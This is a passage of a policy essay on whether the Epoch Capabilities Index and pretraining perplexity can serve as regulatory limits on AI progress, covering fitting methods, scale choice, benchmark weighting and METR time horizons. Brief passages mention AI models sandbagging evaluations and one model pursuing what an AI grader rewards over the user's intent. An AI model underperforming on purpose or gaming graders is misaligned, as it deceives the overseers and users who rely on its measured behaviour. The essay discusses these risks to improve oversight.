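In the paper's version, the software starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. It then takes a few seconds to adjust them all together to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. The calculation uses no release dates, developer names or training compute figures. The steady rise of the frontier over time therefore comes from the scores and wasn't assumed, which matters if a regulator wants to use the index to measure the speed of progress.

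The fit includes a small penalty on large values, called regularisation. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the full expression and says the penalty is meant to make fitting more efficient. It helps, for example, when every model scores zero on a benchmark. Raising that benchmark's estimated difficulty would otherwise always improve the fit slightly, so the estimate would rise without limit. The penalty makes it settle at a high but finite value.

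Even then, the scores don't determine the scale. Every predicted score would stay the same if an assessor doubled every capability and difficulty and halved every slope, or if the assessor added 7 to every capability and difficulty. The assessor therefore has to fix the unit and the zero point by convention, using an anchor benchmark. Ho and colleagues used WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, and set its difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. They repeated the fit with other benchmarks as the anchor, and the estimates changed very little.

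On the paper's scale GPT-4 is at 1.60, o3 at 2.51 and GPT-5 at 2.65, which are awkward numbers to write into a rule. For the published index, Epoch AI stretches the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. At launch the second anchor was GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort. If S and G are the raw values of the two anchors, a model with raw capability C gets

index = 130 + 20 × (C − S)/(G − S)

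The paper gives raw scores of 1.81 for the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 2.65 for GPT-5 at high effort. Setting these to 130 and 150 makes one raw unit about 24 index points. As a rough check, this scale puts o3 at 146.7, close to the 147.06 in Epoch AI's table of record-setting models. It puts GPT-4 at 125. The choice of 130 and 150 doesn't affect the ranking of models, and the size of an index point is arbitrary.

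### The Bayesian version

Epoch AI has since replaced the least-squares fit of its main index with a Bayesian one, although it still uses the older method to re-estimate capabilities for its domain indices. Instead of one best set of numbers, the Bayesian fit produces thousands of sets that are plausible given the scores, and Epoch AI publishes each model's average with a 90% interval. Because Epoch AI rescales each set to put the two anchors at exactly 130 and 150, the anchors have no uncertainty and each interval describes a model's position relative to them.

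The change in how the fit treats noise matters more for a limit on gains. Least squares treats an error of five points the same at 50% as at 97%. The Bayesian fit assumes that scores vary less near the ends of the scale, and it estimates a separate noise level for each benchmark. If a benchmark's typical error is 10 points for a model that is predicted to score 50%, it is 6 points at 90% and just under 3 at 98%.

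This can change the result noticeably. Least squares put the model above, which scored 88% on A and 73% on B, at 2.9. If both benchmarks have a typical error of 10 points in the middle of the scale, the best-fitting value under the new assumptions is about 2.7, because a capability of 2.9 would predict almost 95% on A and a 7-point shortfall there now counts as a serious error. If the reference model were at 2 and the permitted step were 0.8, the model would exceed the step under the old method but not under the new one. A rule that names an index therefore also has to specify the version of the calculation.

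Perfect scores also cause fewer problems in the Bayesian version than on a single benchmark. Epoch AI replaces a model's score of 100% with 99.9%, which has a log-odds of 6.9 instead of infinity, and the model's other scores keep its capability estimate in a reasonable range. For a new benchmark with only a few scores, the fit uses the other benchmarks to estimate how much slopes usually vary and pulls the new slope towards a typical value.

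The rules for including a model have become stricter. The paper excluded models with fewer than four scores. Epoch AI now requires at least four scores between 10% and 90% after the adjustments, and a model that qualifies keeps all its scores, including those outside that range.

This could cause trouble for the models that a limit is meant to catch. GPT-6 Astra scored between 10% and 90% on only two of the five benchmarks in OpenAI's comparison above, and its predecessor did so on three. An assessor with only those five benchmarks could not give either model an index value. A very strong model may score above 90% on so many benchmarks that it has no official value until somebody writes harder ones. The rule would have to cover that case, and the safer default is probably that a model without a value may not be released.

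### Whole benchmarks instead of single questions

Textbook item response theory uses a record of whether each student got each question right, whereas the ECI uses only average scores on whole benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* explains that many benchmarks have published averages but no question-by-question results, so using averages lets the index cover many more benchmarks, over a wider range of difficulty, than earlier attempts to apply item response theory to language models.

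A question's slope measures how sharply it separates stronger students from weaker ones, but a benchmark's slope also depends on how widely its questions are spread in difficulty. Suppose half the questions have a difficulty of 0, half have a difficulty of 4, and each has a slope of 1. A model with a capability of 2 solves 88% of the easy half and 12% of the hard half, so it scores 50%. A model with a capability of 0 scores 26%. A single curve through those two points has a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 0.53, about half that of each question.

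The single curve is also slightly inaccurate. It predicts a score of 11% for a model with a capability of −2, but the true score would be 6%. These errors are largest near the ends of the scale, where the best models fall on older benchmarks and the weakest models fall on new ones.

Using averages also makes the weights somewhat arbitrary. MMLU, a broad knowledge test with about 16,000 questions, enters the fit as one score per model, and so does a FrontierMath tier with fewer than fifty. The paper points out that splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty and entering both would make it count for about twice as much, although the questions would be the same. So whoever decides how to group tasks into benchmarks has some control over the index.

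An assessor with question-level results could notice patterns that an average hides. A model that solves very hard problems but fails easy ones of the same kind may have seen some answers in training or be underperforming on purpose, even if its average score looks normal. A regulator that runs the tests itself would already have these results, so it has less reason than Epoch AI to rely on averages.

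### What the fit assumes

The index assumes that one number describes a model's capability, a deliberate simplification that is clearly false in detail. Still, a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others, even in a different field. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compares how 17 benchmarks rank models and finds a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The median is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories.

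That evidence is a bit weaker than it looks when the rule concerns neighbouring models. If a comparison includes both old and new models, the benchmarks will largely agree just because newer models are better at almost everything. Two models released a month apart by different companies may differ mostly in what they are good at. Ho and colleagues found signs of this in Claude models, which did better on a coding benchmark than their capability predicted and worse on one that uses images.

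People fit on the scale even less well. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a LessWrong post, describes an independent Bayesian version of the index that adds groups of people as test-takers, from the average person up to committees of experts. The single-number version has to leave out benchmarks that people find easy, such as ARC-AGI, because models used to do badly on such puzzles while outscoring most people on exams, and no single ordering of people and models fits both results. This is a problem for OpenAI's proposal to set capability thresholds relative to people, because the threshold would depend on which benchmarks are included. It matters less for a permitted step, which compares one model with another.

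The logistic curve is another assumption, but its exact shape seems to matter little. Ho and colleagues also tried straight lines cut off at 0% and 100%, and these predicted scores about equally well. A more serious difficulty is that the newest benchmarks often have almost no good scores yet. Their data points lie on the flat bottom of the curve, and Ho and colleagues think the fit probably overestimates how hard these benchmarks are.

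The first model to do well on such a benchmark may be much more capable than the last one, or the benchmark may be easier than it seemed. Which explanation the fit favors depends mostly on the model's other scores. If those are ordinary, the fit will mostly lower the benchmark's estimated difficulty, and the index will rise only a little. That is reasonable on average, but it means that the index can understate a sudden gain in one new field.

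The method also needs enough models with scores on both old and new benchmarks. When the paper relaxed its minimum number of scores per model, the estimates stayed similar overall, but more models came out implausibly high or low. Its main analysis leaves out data from before 2023 because they are too sparse. This matters less for a permitted step than for a long trend, because the reference model and the new one are close in time and an assessor can run both on the whole set of benchmarks. Anyone measuring a long trend is unlikely to be able to rely on that, since older models such as GPT-3 will probably never be run on all of them.

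### How well it predicts

The paper tests the model with tenfold cross-validation, which splits the scores into ten parts, fits the model on nine, predicts the tenth, and repeats until every part has been predicted. It reports that the predictions explain 86% of the variation in scores, with a mean squared error of 0.0098, or a typical error of about 10 percentage points. Always guessing the overall average would give a typical error of about 27 points.

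The paper's table mixes figures from the fit itself with figures from cross-validation without labeling them. But the table's value for the Akaike information criterion, a measure of fit that takes the number of parameters into account, implies a typical error of about 7 points on the scores the model was fitted to. The 10-point error is therefore almost certainly the one for held-out scores. A gap between the two errors is normal for a model with 253 free parameters and 1,324 scores.

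An error of 10 percentage points is acceptable for filling gaps in a table but too large for judging a small step from one benchmark. On WeirdML, a five-point step on the index corresponds to only about 10 percentage points, the same as the typical error. Averaging over twenty benchmarks would reduce the typical error to about 2 points if the errors were independent. They are not fully independent, because a model that beats its prediction on one coding benchmark will often beat it on another.

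Cross-validation also tests an easier case than the one a regulator faces. When it hides one score, the fit usually still includes the same model's scores on other benchmarks and other models' scores on the same benchmark. A regulator has to judge a model that may be stronger than any before it, on benchmarks where no earlier model did well, and accurate predictions of the hidden scores are only weak evidence about that case. An assessor could test the harder case by hiding every score of the newest models on the newest benchmarks.

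The index was also checked against METR's time horizons, which were not used in the fit. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. A straight line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon was fitted on about 60% of the models with a published horizon and checked on the rest. The line explained 85% of the variation. GPQA Diamond alone explained 75%, and the median across the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62%. FrontierMath explained 97%, more than the index, but only about ten models had both figures, and a high correlation is easy to get with so few points.

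## Whether equal index steps are equal gains in capability

A limit of five index points per model treats a step from 130 to 135 and a step from 165 to 170 as the same size. Benchmark scores cannot show whether the two steps are equal, because an assessor can stretch one part of the scale and squeeze another without changing any predicted score. The equal spacing is a choice Epoch AI made when it built the index, and this choice matters much more for some rules than for others.

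### Changing the unit and bending the scale

The ECI predicts that a model of capability C will score σ(α × (C − D)) on a benchmark of difficulty D and slope α. Suppose an assessor replaces every capability with C' = aC + b, where a is any positive number, does the same to every difficulty, and divides every slope by a. Then

α' × (C' − D') = (α/a) × (aC + b − aD − b) = α × (C − D)

and every predicted score stays the same. Two assessors who choose different values of a and b differ only as people who use miles and kilometres do. A limit of five points on one scale is a limit of 5a points on the other, and the same models pass.

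A percentage limit would permit different steps on different scales. GPT-5 is 15% above Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the published scale (150 against 130) but 46% above it on the raw scale (2.65 against 1.81). The effect of a rule that no model may be more than 5% above the last would depend on where Epoch AI happened to put zero.

The assessor can also bend the scale. Let X = 2^((C − 130)/10), so that X is 1 for a model at 130 and doubles with every ten index points, and convert each difficulty D to a number Y in the same way. The formula for the score becomes

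score = X^p / (X^p + Y^p)

where p is 14.4 times the benchmark's old slope. For a model at 150 on WeirdML, the old formula gives 59%. On the new scale the model is at 4, WeirdML is at 2.91 and p is 1.15, which also gives 59%. The same holds for every model and benchmark, so no score could ever favour one scale over the other.

Equal steps on the ECI are unequal on the new scale. Going from 130 to 135 on the ECI is a rise of 0.41 on the new scale, from 1 to 1.41, while going from 165 to 170 is a rise of 4.7, from 11.3 to 16, which is eleven times as large. If a rule allowed each model a rise of 0.41 on the new scale, the successor to a model at 165 on the ECI could reach only about 165.5. Frederic Lord used an exponential rescaling of this kind in his 1980 textbook, *Applications of Item Response Theory to Practical Testing Problems*, to show that the usual ability scale is only one of many.

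Epoch AI assumes that every benchmark has a logistic curve, differing only in position and steepness. This gives the index a definite spacing, because only linear changes of scale preserve that shape. But the shape is an assumption, and Ho and colleagues also tried cut-off straight lines, which did about as well. The logistic curve treats a rise from 85% to 95% on a benchmark as about three times the gain from 50% to 60%, while the straight line treats them as equal. The choice of curve makes little difference to the overall trend over many years and many overlapping benchmarks, but it can noticeably change the distance between two neighbouring models, which is what a permitted step limits.

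### Ordinal and interval scales

The psychologist S. S. Stevens distinguished ordinal, interval and ratio scales in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946). An ordinal scale gives only an order, like the finishing places in a race, where the winner may be a second or an hour ahead of the runner-up. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, equal differences are equal amounts, but the zero is arbitrary. A ratio scale, such as length, also has a true zero, so "twice as long" is meaningful.

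A ceiling requires only an ordinal scale. If no model may score above 170, rescaling the index in any way that preserves the order of scores leaves the same models above the limit. A permitted step compares differences at different levels of the index, so it requires an interval scale, on which equal differences represent equal gains in capability.

For a monitor that watches for acceleration, the choice of scale matters only in some cases. A steady 14 points a year on the ECI becomes growth of 2.6 times a year on the doubling scale, so a gradual acceleration can appear or disappear when the scale changes. A sudden doubling of speed remains visible, because any smooth rescaling stretches the trend just before and just after the break by the same factor. For the same reason, an assessor can safely compare the steps of two companies that both start from an ECI score of 160.

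Psychologists have argued for decades about whether mental tests produce interval scales. The strongest case is for Georg Rasch's version of item response theory, because it gives every question the same slope, so one more unit of ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor on every question. The ECI's benchmarks have different slopes. Five index points multiply the odds of success by 1.5 on WeirdML and by 2.9 on ARC-AGI.

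Joel Michell objected in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?* (2008) that psychometrics assumes abilities are quantities when it should test that hypothesis. Denny Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh had answered an earlier version of his argument in *Why Psychometrics Is Not Pathological* (2004). They argued that a statistical model of test scores does test whether abilities are quantities, though only together with the model's other assumptions. Their defence gives the ECI little support, because the bent scale passes every test that the ordinary one passes.

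American schools faced this practical problem in the 1980s. They wanted to follow children's progress on one scale from the early grades upwards, which meant linking easy tests to hard ones, as the ECI does. Wendy Yen discussed the result in *The Choice of Scale for Educational Measurement* (1986). Under an older method, scores within a grade were more spread out in higher grades, while under item response theory they were closer together. Whether strong pupils appeared to be pulling away from weak ones therefore depended on the method.

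### The argument that capability has no good y-axis

Some critics conclude that AI capability has no good y-axis, meaning no scale on which one unit is always the same amount of improvement. An assessor has to infer a model's skill from its benchmark score, and then infer from that skill whatever the rule is about, such as the ability to do AI research unaided. Rough inferences are usually enough to rank models, so a model that does better on a good programming test is probably the better programmer. But the size of a difference in scores shows the size of the difference in capability only if both inferences are very precise. Somebody who types 80 words a minute is exactly twice as fast as somebody who types 40, but nobody would infer that the faster typist is twice as good at office work.

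The critics' most serious claim is that existing models influence which benchmarks get written. Designers write tasks that current models mostly fail and the next ones might pass. When reasoning models arrived in 2024, many of the new benchmarks covered mathematics, coding and multi-step problems, the areas where those models are strongest. The index may have risen faster that year partly because its contents shifted towards these areas.

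The newer benchmarks also have steeper slopes, on average about one and a half times those of benchmarks from before 2024. In principle, the fit accounts for this by assigning a smaller capability gain to each percentage point on a steeper benchmark, but its small penalty on large values lowers the slopes. Without the penalty, the newer slopes would be about twice the older ones. If the penalty makes steep benchmarks look shallower than they are, the fit probably overestimates the capability gains on them.

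This is far from proof that the acceleration was an illusion, because a real jump in ability would also have led designers to write harder tests of reasoning. WeirdML, which has a shallow slope, shows no acceleration, as the critics would expect, but it is a single benchmark. Still, a model's gain on the index depends partly on which tests people chose to write that year, so a developer that narrowly exceeded a limit could fairly complain.

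A regulator can accept most of these objections and still use the index. The cost of living has no single correct definition either, but governments raise pensions in line with an official price index because statisticians publish their method and nobody can change it to suit one pensioner. A permitted step likewise needs a fixed calculation, published in advance, that applies to every developer.

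The convention is also more useful if it follows regular patterns. Ho and colleagues find that the index rises nearly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. If software stays the same, equal index steps therefore correspond to equal multiplications of compute, whether a model starts at 130 or at 170. Developers plan training runs in such multiples, so they can use this relationship to forecast how much a run will raise the index.

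Even if the index rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, equal index steps may not be equal gains in capability. A scale that doubles with each fixed step in the index would then follow a power law in compute, which is just as simple. METR's time horizons grow exponentially as the index rises, so each index point adds more to the time horizon than the last.

The reply therefore justifies the index as a fair and predictable measure, but it gives no reason to think that a five-point step is safe at 170 just because one was safe at 150. The regulator needs new evidence fairly often on whether the step is still safe. On the doubling scale, a five-point step from 165 is 41% larger than one from 160, which is tolerable, but after a year's progress of 14 points the same step is 2.6 times as large.

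### Restating a step as pass rates

The formula that produces the index also runs backwards. An assessor can put a capability, a difficulty and a slope into it and read off the score that a typical model at that level should get. With the difficulty of 145.4 that WeirdML and ARC-AGI share, and their slopes of 0.08 and 0.21, a five-point step looks like this:

| Step on the index | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
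|---|---|---|
| 130 to 135 | 23% to 30% | 4% to 10% |
| 145 to 150 | 49% to 59% | 48% to 72% |
| 165 to 170 | 83% to 88% | 98% to 99% |

The predicted scores stay the same under every rescaling above, so a legislator who reads "from 48% to 72% on ARC-AGI" learns something about the models' behaviour. The table also shows that each step has to come with benchmarks suited to its level. The last step is a gain of one percentage point on ARC-AGI, so an assessor would have to restate it on a harder benchmark.

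Epoch AI publishes such translations for GSM8K, OTIS Mock AIME and the first three tiers of FrontierMath, along with models' actual scores. In an autumn 2025 edition of the index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the anchor at 130, scored 7% on OTIS and 1% on FrontierMath. GPT-5, the anchor at 150, scored 87% and 25%. Most of the gain on OTIS came between 130 and 140, and most of the gain on FrontierMath came between 140 and 150.

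The observed scores also show that a model's index value only loosely predicts its score on a given benchmark. Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok-3 mini and o3-mini all had index values between 139.9 and 140.5 in their stronger settings, but they scored 60%, 71%, 78% and 77% on OTIS, a spread of 18 points. A rule should use the expected pass rates to explain the limit and the index to decide whether a model meets it. Making each pass rate binding would bring back all the problems of single benchmarks.

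For a limit written today, the assessor would also want to describe the step in advance. Grok-3 mini's 6% and o3-mini's 11% on FrontierMath suggest a typical score of perhaps 8% at 140 on the index, and GPT-5 scored 25% at 150. Continuing that curve gives about 40% at 155. A regulator could then describe a five-point step from GPT-5 as going from 25% of these problems to about 40%, and mathematicians could judge whether that is a small change.

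### Perplexity as a rival unit

Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI wants a unit that doesn't depend on tasks. His post *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, proposes perplexity as a shared measure of progress across companies.

To calculate log-perplexity, a tester takes text that the model did not see in training, records the probability the model gave each actual next token, and averages the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities. If the probabilities are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the average is 1.39 and the perplexity is e^1.39, or 4, as if the model had been guessing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. A model that predicts text well can also be used to compress it well, because text takes fewer bits to store when it is mostly predictable, and Pachocki describes pretraining as building a compressor.

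He gives log-perplexities for OpenAI's models on a set of the company's own code. The last column below converts them to the typical probability each model gave to the correct token, assuming natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Model | Ability that Pachocki links to it | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation | 37% |
| 0.91 | GPT-4 | Useful step-by-step reasoning | 40% |
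| 0.76 | The model that began to solve open problems | New mathematics | 47% |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | A future model | Unknown | About 50% |

Pachocki thinks task benchmarks saturate too quickly to measure long-run progress. GPT-4 largely saturated the tests of GPT-2's time, and most of today's tests would make little sense for GPT-2. OpenAI has instead used perplexity to guide its pretraining for years. He also thinks that surprising new abilities come mainly from better pretraining, and that later training mostly brings them out. OpenAI did not know beforehand which abilities would appear at which perplexity value, and he expects more transformative ones between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be.

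He therefore proposes limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", that developers would not cross until they can understand and monitor AI systems well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to today's method of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Because the limits are successive ceilings, they do not require equal steps. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) adds, citing Reuters, that the proposal does not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

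### Four weaknesses that Pachocki concedes

Companies can't easily compare their figures, because they use different test sets and train on different mixtures of data. Taylor and McCoy point out in *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* that even on the same text, the way a model splits text into tokens systematically changes the result. Suppose two models each assign a 1,000-byte passage a total negative log-probability of 250. If one splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 300, their log-perplexities are 1.0 and 0.83. That gap is larger than the one between GPT-4 and the model that produced new mathematics. Dividing the total by bytes instead of tokens removes the difference between the two models.

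The result also changes with the length of the input and the way the tester cuts long texts into overlapping windows (*Rethinking Perplexity*, 2026), so a shared limit would have to fix both. These problems look solvable. Microsoft has reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's test set with the same tokenizer, close to the result for the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, written for AI Futures Project, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a third party could fairly easily build a common test set.

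Perplexity also doesn't correspond to any task people care about, and it can rank a less accurate model above a more accurate one. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that a more confident model needs a matching gain in accuracy before its perplexity improves. For example, a model choosing between two options might be right 80% of the time and always give its choice a probability of 60%, for a log-perplexity of 0.59. A second model that is right 85% of the time but always gives its choice 99.9% has a worse log-perplexity, 1.04, because confident mistakes are penalized heavily. A large general model is unlikely to be so badly calibrated, but a developer that wanted to stay under a limit could miscalibrate one on purpose.

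The most damaging concession is that perplexity misses progress made after pretraining. Pachocki notes that models become much more capable when they reason at length before answering, though their perplexity doesn't fall. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build still smarter systems despite the limit.

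Finally, log-perplexity can't reach zero, because some of what comes next in a text is unpredictable, and nobody knows how low it can go. A fall from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove 11% of the remaining gap if the floor were 0, 31% if it were 0.5, and half if it were 0.6. Pachocki, who advocates the measure, expects small gains near the floor to mean larger leaps in intelligence. So although perplexity has a natural unit, equal steps in it are not equal gains in capability either.

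### Gaming, unused progress and the sudden fall of 2026

Larsen and colleagues also point out that a developer can deliberately spoil the measure. A model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity on any text that contains one, yet it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice this at once. It would be harder to judge a company that had changed its tokenizer or begun to train for something other than predicting the next token, since it might have good reasons. Auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps use the same further training that could expose sandbagging.

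They also worry that companies would keep discovering better training methods that the limit stopped them from using. These methods could leak, or a company could jump ahead as soon as the limit was relaxed. An index ceiling would create the same problem. The three authors prefer other ways of pacing but still favour a perplexity limit if a reasonable third party applies it. They would support it much more strongly if it also restrained research on better algorithms.

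OpenAI's record gives the proposal some urgency. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to its figures, leaving out an internal OpenAI model, and finds a break in February 2026. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and 0.156 a year after it, seven times as fast. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 takes under five months at the new rate and almost three years at the old one.

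The cause of the acceleration is disputed. OpenAI attributes it mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to AI systems automating the work. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. If so, the steep line shows a company catching up, and it may soon flatten. A ceiling would apply in either case, but a regulator that extrapolated the line to predict when the ceiling would start to matter could be wrong by years.

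Progress also looks fast at different times on the index and on perplexity. A perplexity limit would hardly have restricted OpenAI between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, when its pretraining strength changed little. Over the same period, its best model's ECI score rose from about 126 to at least 150, nearly five steps of five points. A regulator that adopted a perplexity ceiling would still need a separate limit on the finished model.

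## Choosing the benchmarks and keeping the set comparable over time

A composite index can measure only what its benchmarks test, so whoever picks the benchmarks decides what the limit restricts. Suppose a new model is 12 points better than its predecessor at programming and no better at anything else. If an index averages 40 benchmarks and 30 of them test programming, the model gains nine points on the index. With 20 programming benchmarks it gains six, and with ten it gains three. Under a permitted step of five points, the developer could release the model only if the assessor had picked the set with ten programming benchmarks.

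### Fields and their weights

The ECI doesn't take a simple average, but thirty programming scores still pull a model's value harder than ten do. Epoch AI's set includes these benchmarks:

| Field | Some of the ECI's benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | GSM8K, OTIS Mock AIME, FrontierMath |
| Science and general knowledge | GPQA Diamond, MMLU |
| Common-sense reasoning | WinoGrande |
| Abstract puzzles | ARC-AGI |
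| Machine learning | WeirdML |

The mix of benchmarks partly reflects which tests researchers happened to write and which ones developers chose to run. This mix is fine for describing general progress, but a regulator would have to justify the proportions. Epoch AI also publishes separate values for mathematics and software engineering, which help an assessor see whether a gain came from one of those fields.

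A regulator could go further and fix each field's weight by fitting one index per field and averaging the field indices in proportions it had announced beforehand. Adding ten new programming benchmarks would then make the programming value more precise without increasing its share of the total. This method requires enough good benchmarks in every field, and some fields have very few. The average could also still hide a sharp gain in a dangerous field, so those fields probably need limits of their own.

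### Tasks that a computer can mark

Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that benchmarks are mostly made of tasks that are well defined, self-contained and easy to verify. In much human work, though, one task depends on another, the goal changes halfway through, and colleagues may disagree about whether somebody did the job well. Benchmark designers avoid such work because it is hard to grade. A computer can check thousands of answers overnight, while an expert who reads essays is slow and expensive, and may give the same essay a different mark next week.

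METR acknowledges that the tasks behind its time horizons differ from real ones. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes its list of differences. METR's tasks can be scored automatically, involve no other agents to work with or compete against, rarely require careful use of a limited resource, and are rarely punishing.

Developers can train models most easily on tasks that a computer can mark, because reinforcement learning needs a reward for each attempt. Benchmarks consist mostly of such tasks, so models improve fastest on the kind of work that benchmarks test, and an index built from them probably rises faster than general ability. METR has said that Anthropic's internal index may exaggerate real gains for this reason, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

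This error mostly makes a limit stricter, since the measured gain is larger than the real one. The opposite error is dangerous. If a developer found a way to train judgement, its next model might be far more useful for choosing research directions, but the index would hardly rise.

METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), presents tests of public models on abilities that bear on AI research. According to its full title, these abilities are also "getting harder to measure". The update includes time horizons and an index called the MCI, with an appendix on its modelling method.

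*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, reports that the new task suite includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. It also reports that the exponential trend continues on tasks with checkable answers. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

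The models did much worse at work that requires judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Newsroom America reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Faisal reports that no model cleared the bar on judgement-heavy work, so the press accounts disagree about how to read a borderline result.

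Ratings such as "clearly below" and "borderline above" don't give a regulator a numerical difference to compare with five points. The regulator could instead have experts mark the work blind and use the share of acceptable answers as a score. With 20 such tasks, the standard error of a score near 50% is about 11 points, and the Bayesian version of the ECI would give such a noisy benchmark little weight. This is another argument for fixed weights, which would keep judgement in the index even though it is hard to measure.

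AI graders would be cheaper, but a model can learn what they rate highly. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi describes OpenAI's November 2026 model as very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. He also finds that it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what it has been asked to do. A model with both of these problems could still have a high index value.

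### Benchmark trends and work inside the companies

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam tries to measure how far benchmarks are from real work. He starts from a rule of thumb that about five ECI points correspond to a doubling of METR's 80% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. He then compares the horizons this rule predicts with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own AI agents.

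At Google, agents reached 80% success on research tasks of about nine minutes. At OpenAI the figure was about 16 minutes, after Naam raised it to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and for faults in the agents' tools. The benchmark-based estimates were 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. METR had expected some gap, perhaps up to tenfold, because the programmers it times are generally skilled, and a specialist in a particular field often finishes much faster.

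A defender of the index can reply that a limit needs only a consistent measure, just as a clock that is ten minutes fast still times a race correctly. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 25 index points by Naam's rule of thumb. If that factor stayed the same, a five-point step would double the length of task a model can manage both on benchmarks and inside OpenAI, and the limit would work as intended.

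Naam would say that the factor is growing. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend predicts. If so, five index points represent less real progress every year, and a fixed step becomes stricter.

OpenAI's figures give some support to both sides. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update of November 2026 reports that between March and October its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. As a rough calculation, if the log-odds of success fall linearly with the logarithm of task length, the length of task that agents complete half the time rose from about 50 minutes to a little over two hours, a factor of 2.6. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months would give a factor of 3.8 over the same seven months. But the length of task that agents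 complete 80% of the time rose only from about 13 minutes to 16.

The 80% figures are only indicative, because they lie far outside the range that OpenAI measured, but they are close to Naam's. They suggest that the gap is so wide partly because success on real tasks depends only weakly on how long the tasks are. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. To reach 80% overall, a developer has to improve agents at the kinds of work they do badly, rather than just enable them to work for longer.

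The two success rates rose by 1.0 and 1.3 in log-odds. A frontier that climbs 14 index points a year gains about eight in seven months, which should add 0.7 to the log-odds on a benchmark as shallow as WeirdML and 1.7 on one as steep as ARC-AGI. Both increases fall within that range, so OpenAI's internal tasks behaved much like an ordinary benchmark. This is fairly good evidence for the reply, although it comes from one company's estimates over seven months.

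METR's own data also give the reply some support. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses the human completion times on which the horizons depend. An error in those times as large as the spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount cancels when an assessor takes the ratio of two models' horizons.

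An error that grows with difficulty does not cancel. ErnestScribbler describes one that the available data could not test. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, their times would be too short, and the doubling time could also be wrong. The choice of tasks can distort the doubling time too. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post on an earlier update, warns that the faster trend since 2024 may be an artefact of METR's tasks, which all involve coding, an area AI companies concentrate on. So the reply works as long as the companies' training priorities and the contents of the index stay roughly the same, but both will change over several years.

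### Who holds the tasks, who runs them and how hard they try

Anyone can check a public benchmark for mistakes and rerun a published result, but developers can also train on its questions, either deliberately or because the questions have spread across the web. With a private benchmark, outsiders have to trust the owner's account of what it contains. It also becomes less private each time an assessor tests a model through the developer's servers, because the developer receives the questions. A regulator could have models tested on machines that the assessor controls, or treat a private set as public after a fixed number of uses.

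A mix of public and private questions is probably best. If a model does much better on the public half than on a private half of similar difficulty, the public questions may have leaked into its training data. Someone has to match the halves for difficulty before any model sees them.

Scores also depend on who runs the test. Epoch AI's mix of its own and outside scores is reasonable for a research project, but under a rule with penalties, one assessor should test both the reference model and its successor, with the same code, in the same month. Developers' own launch charts are a poor substitute, because the developer decides which tests appear. Zvi calls the ones for Astra 6.2 "somewhat selected".

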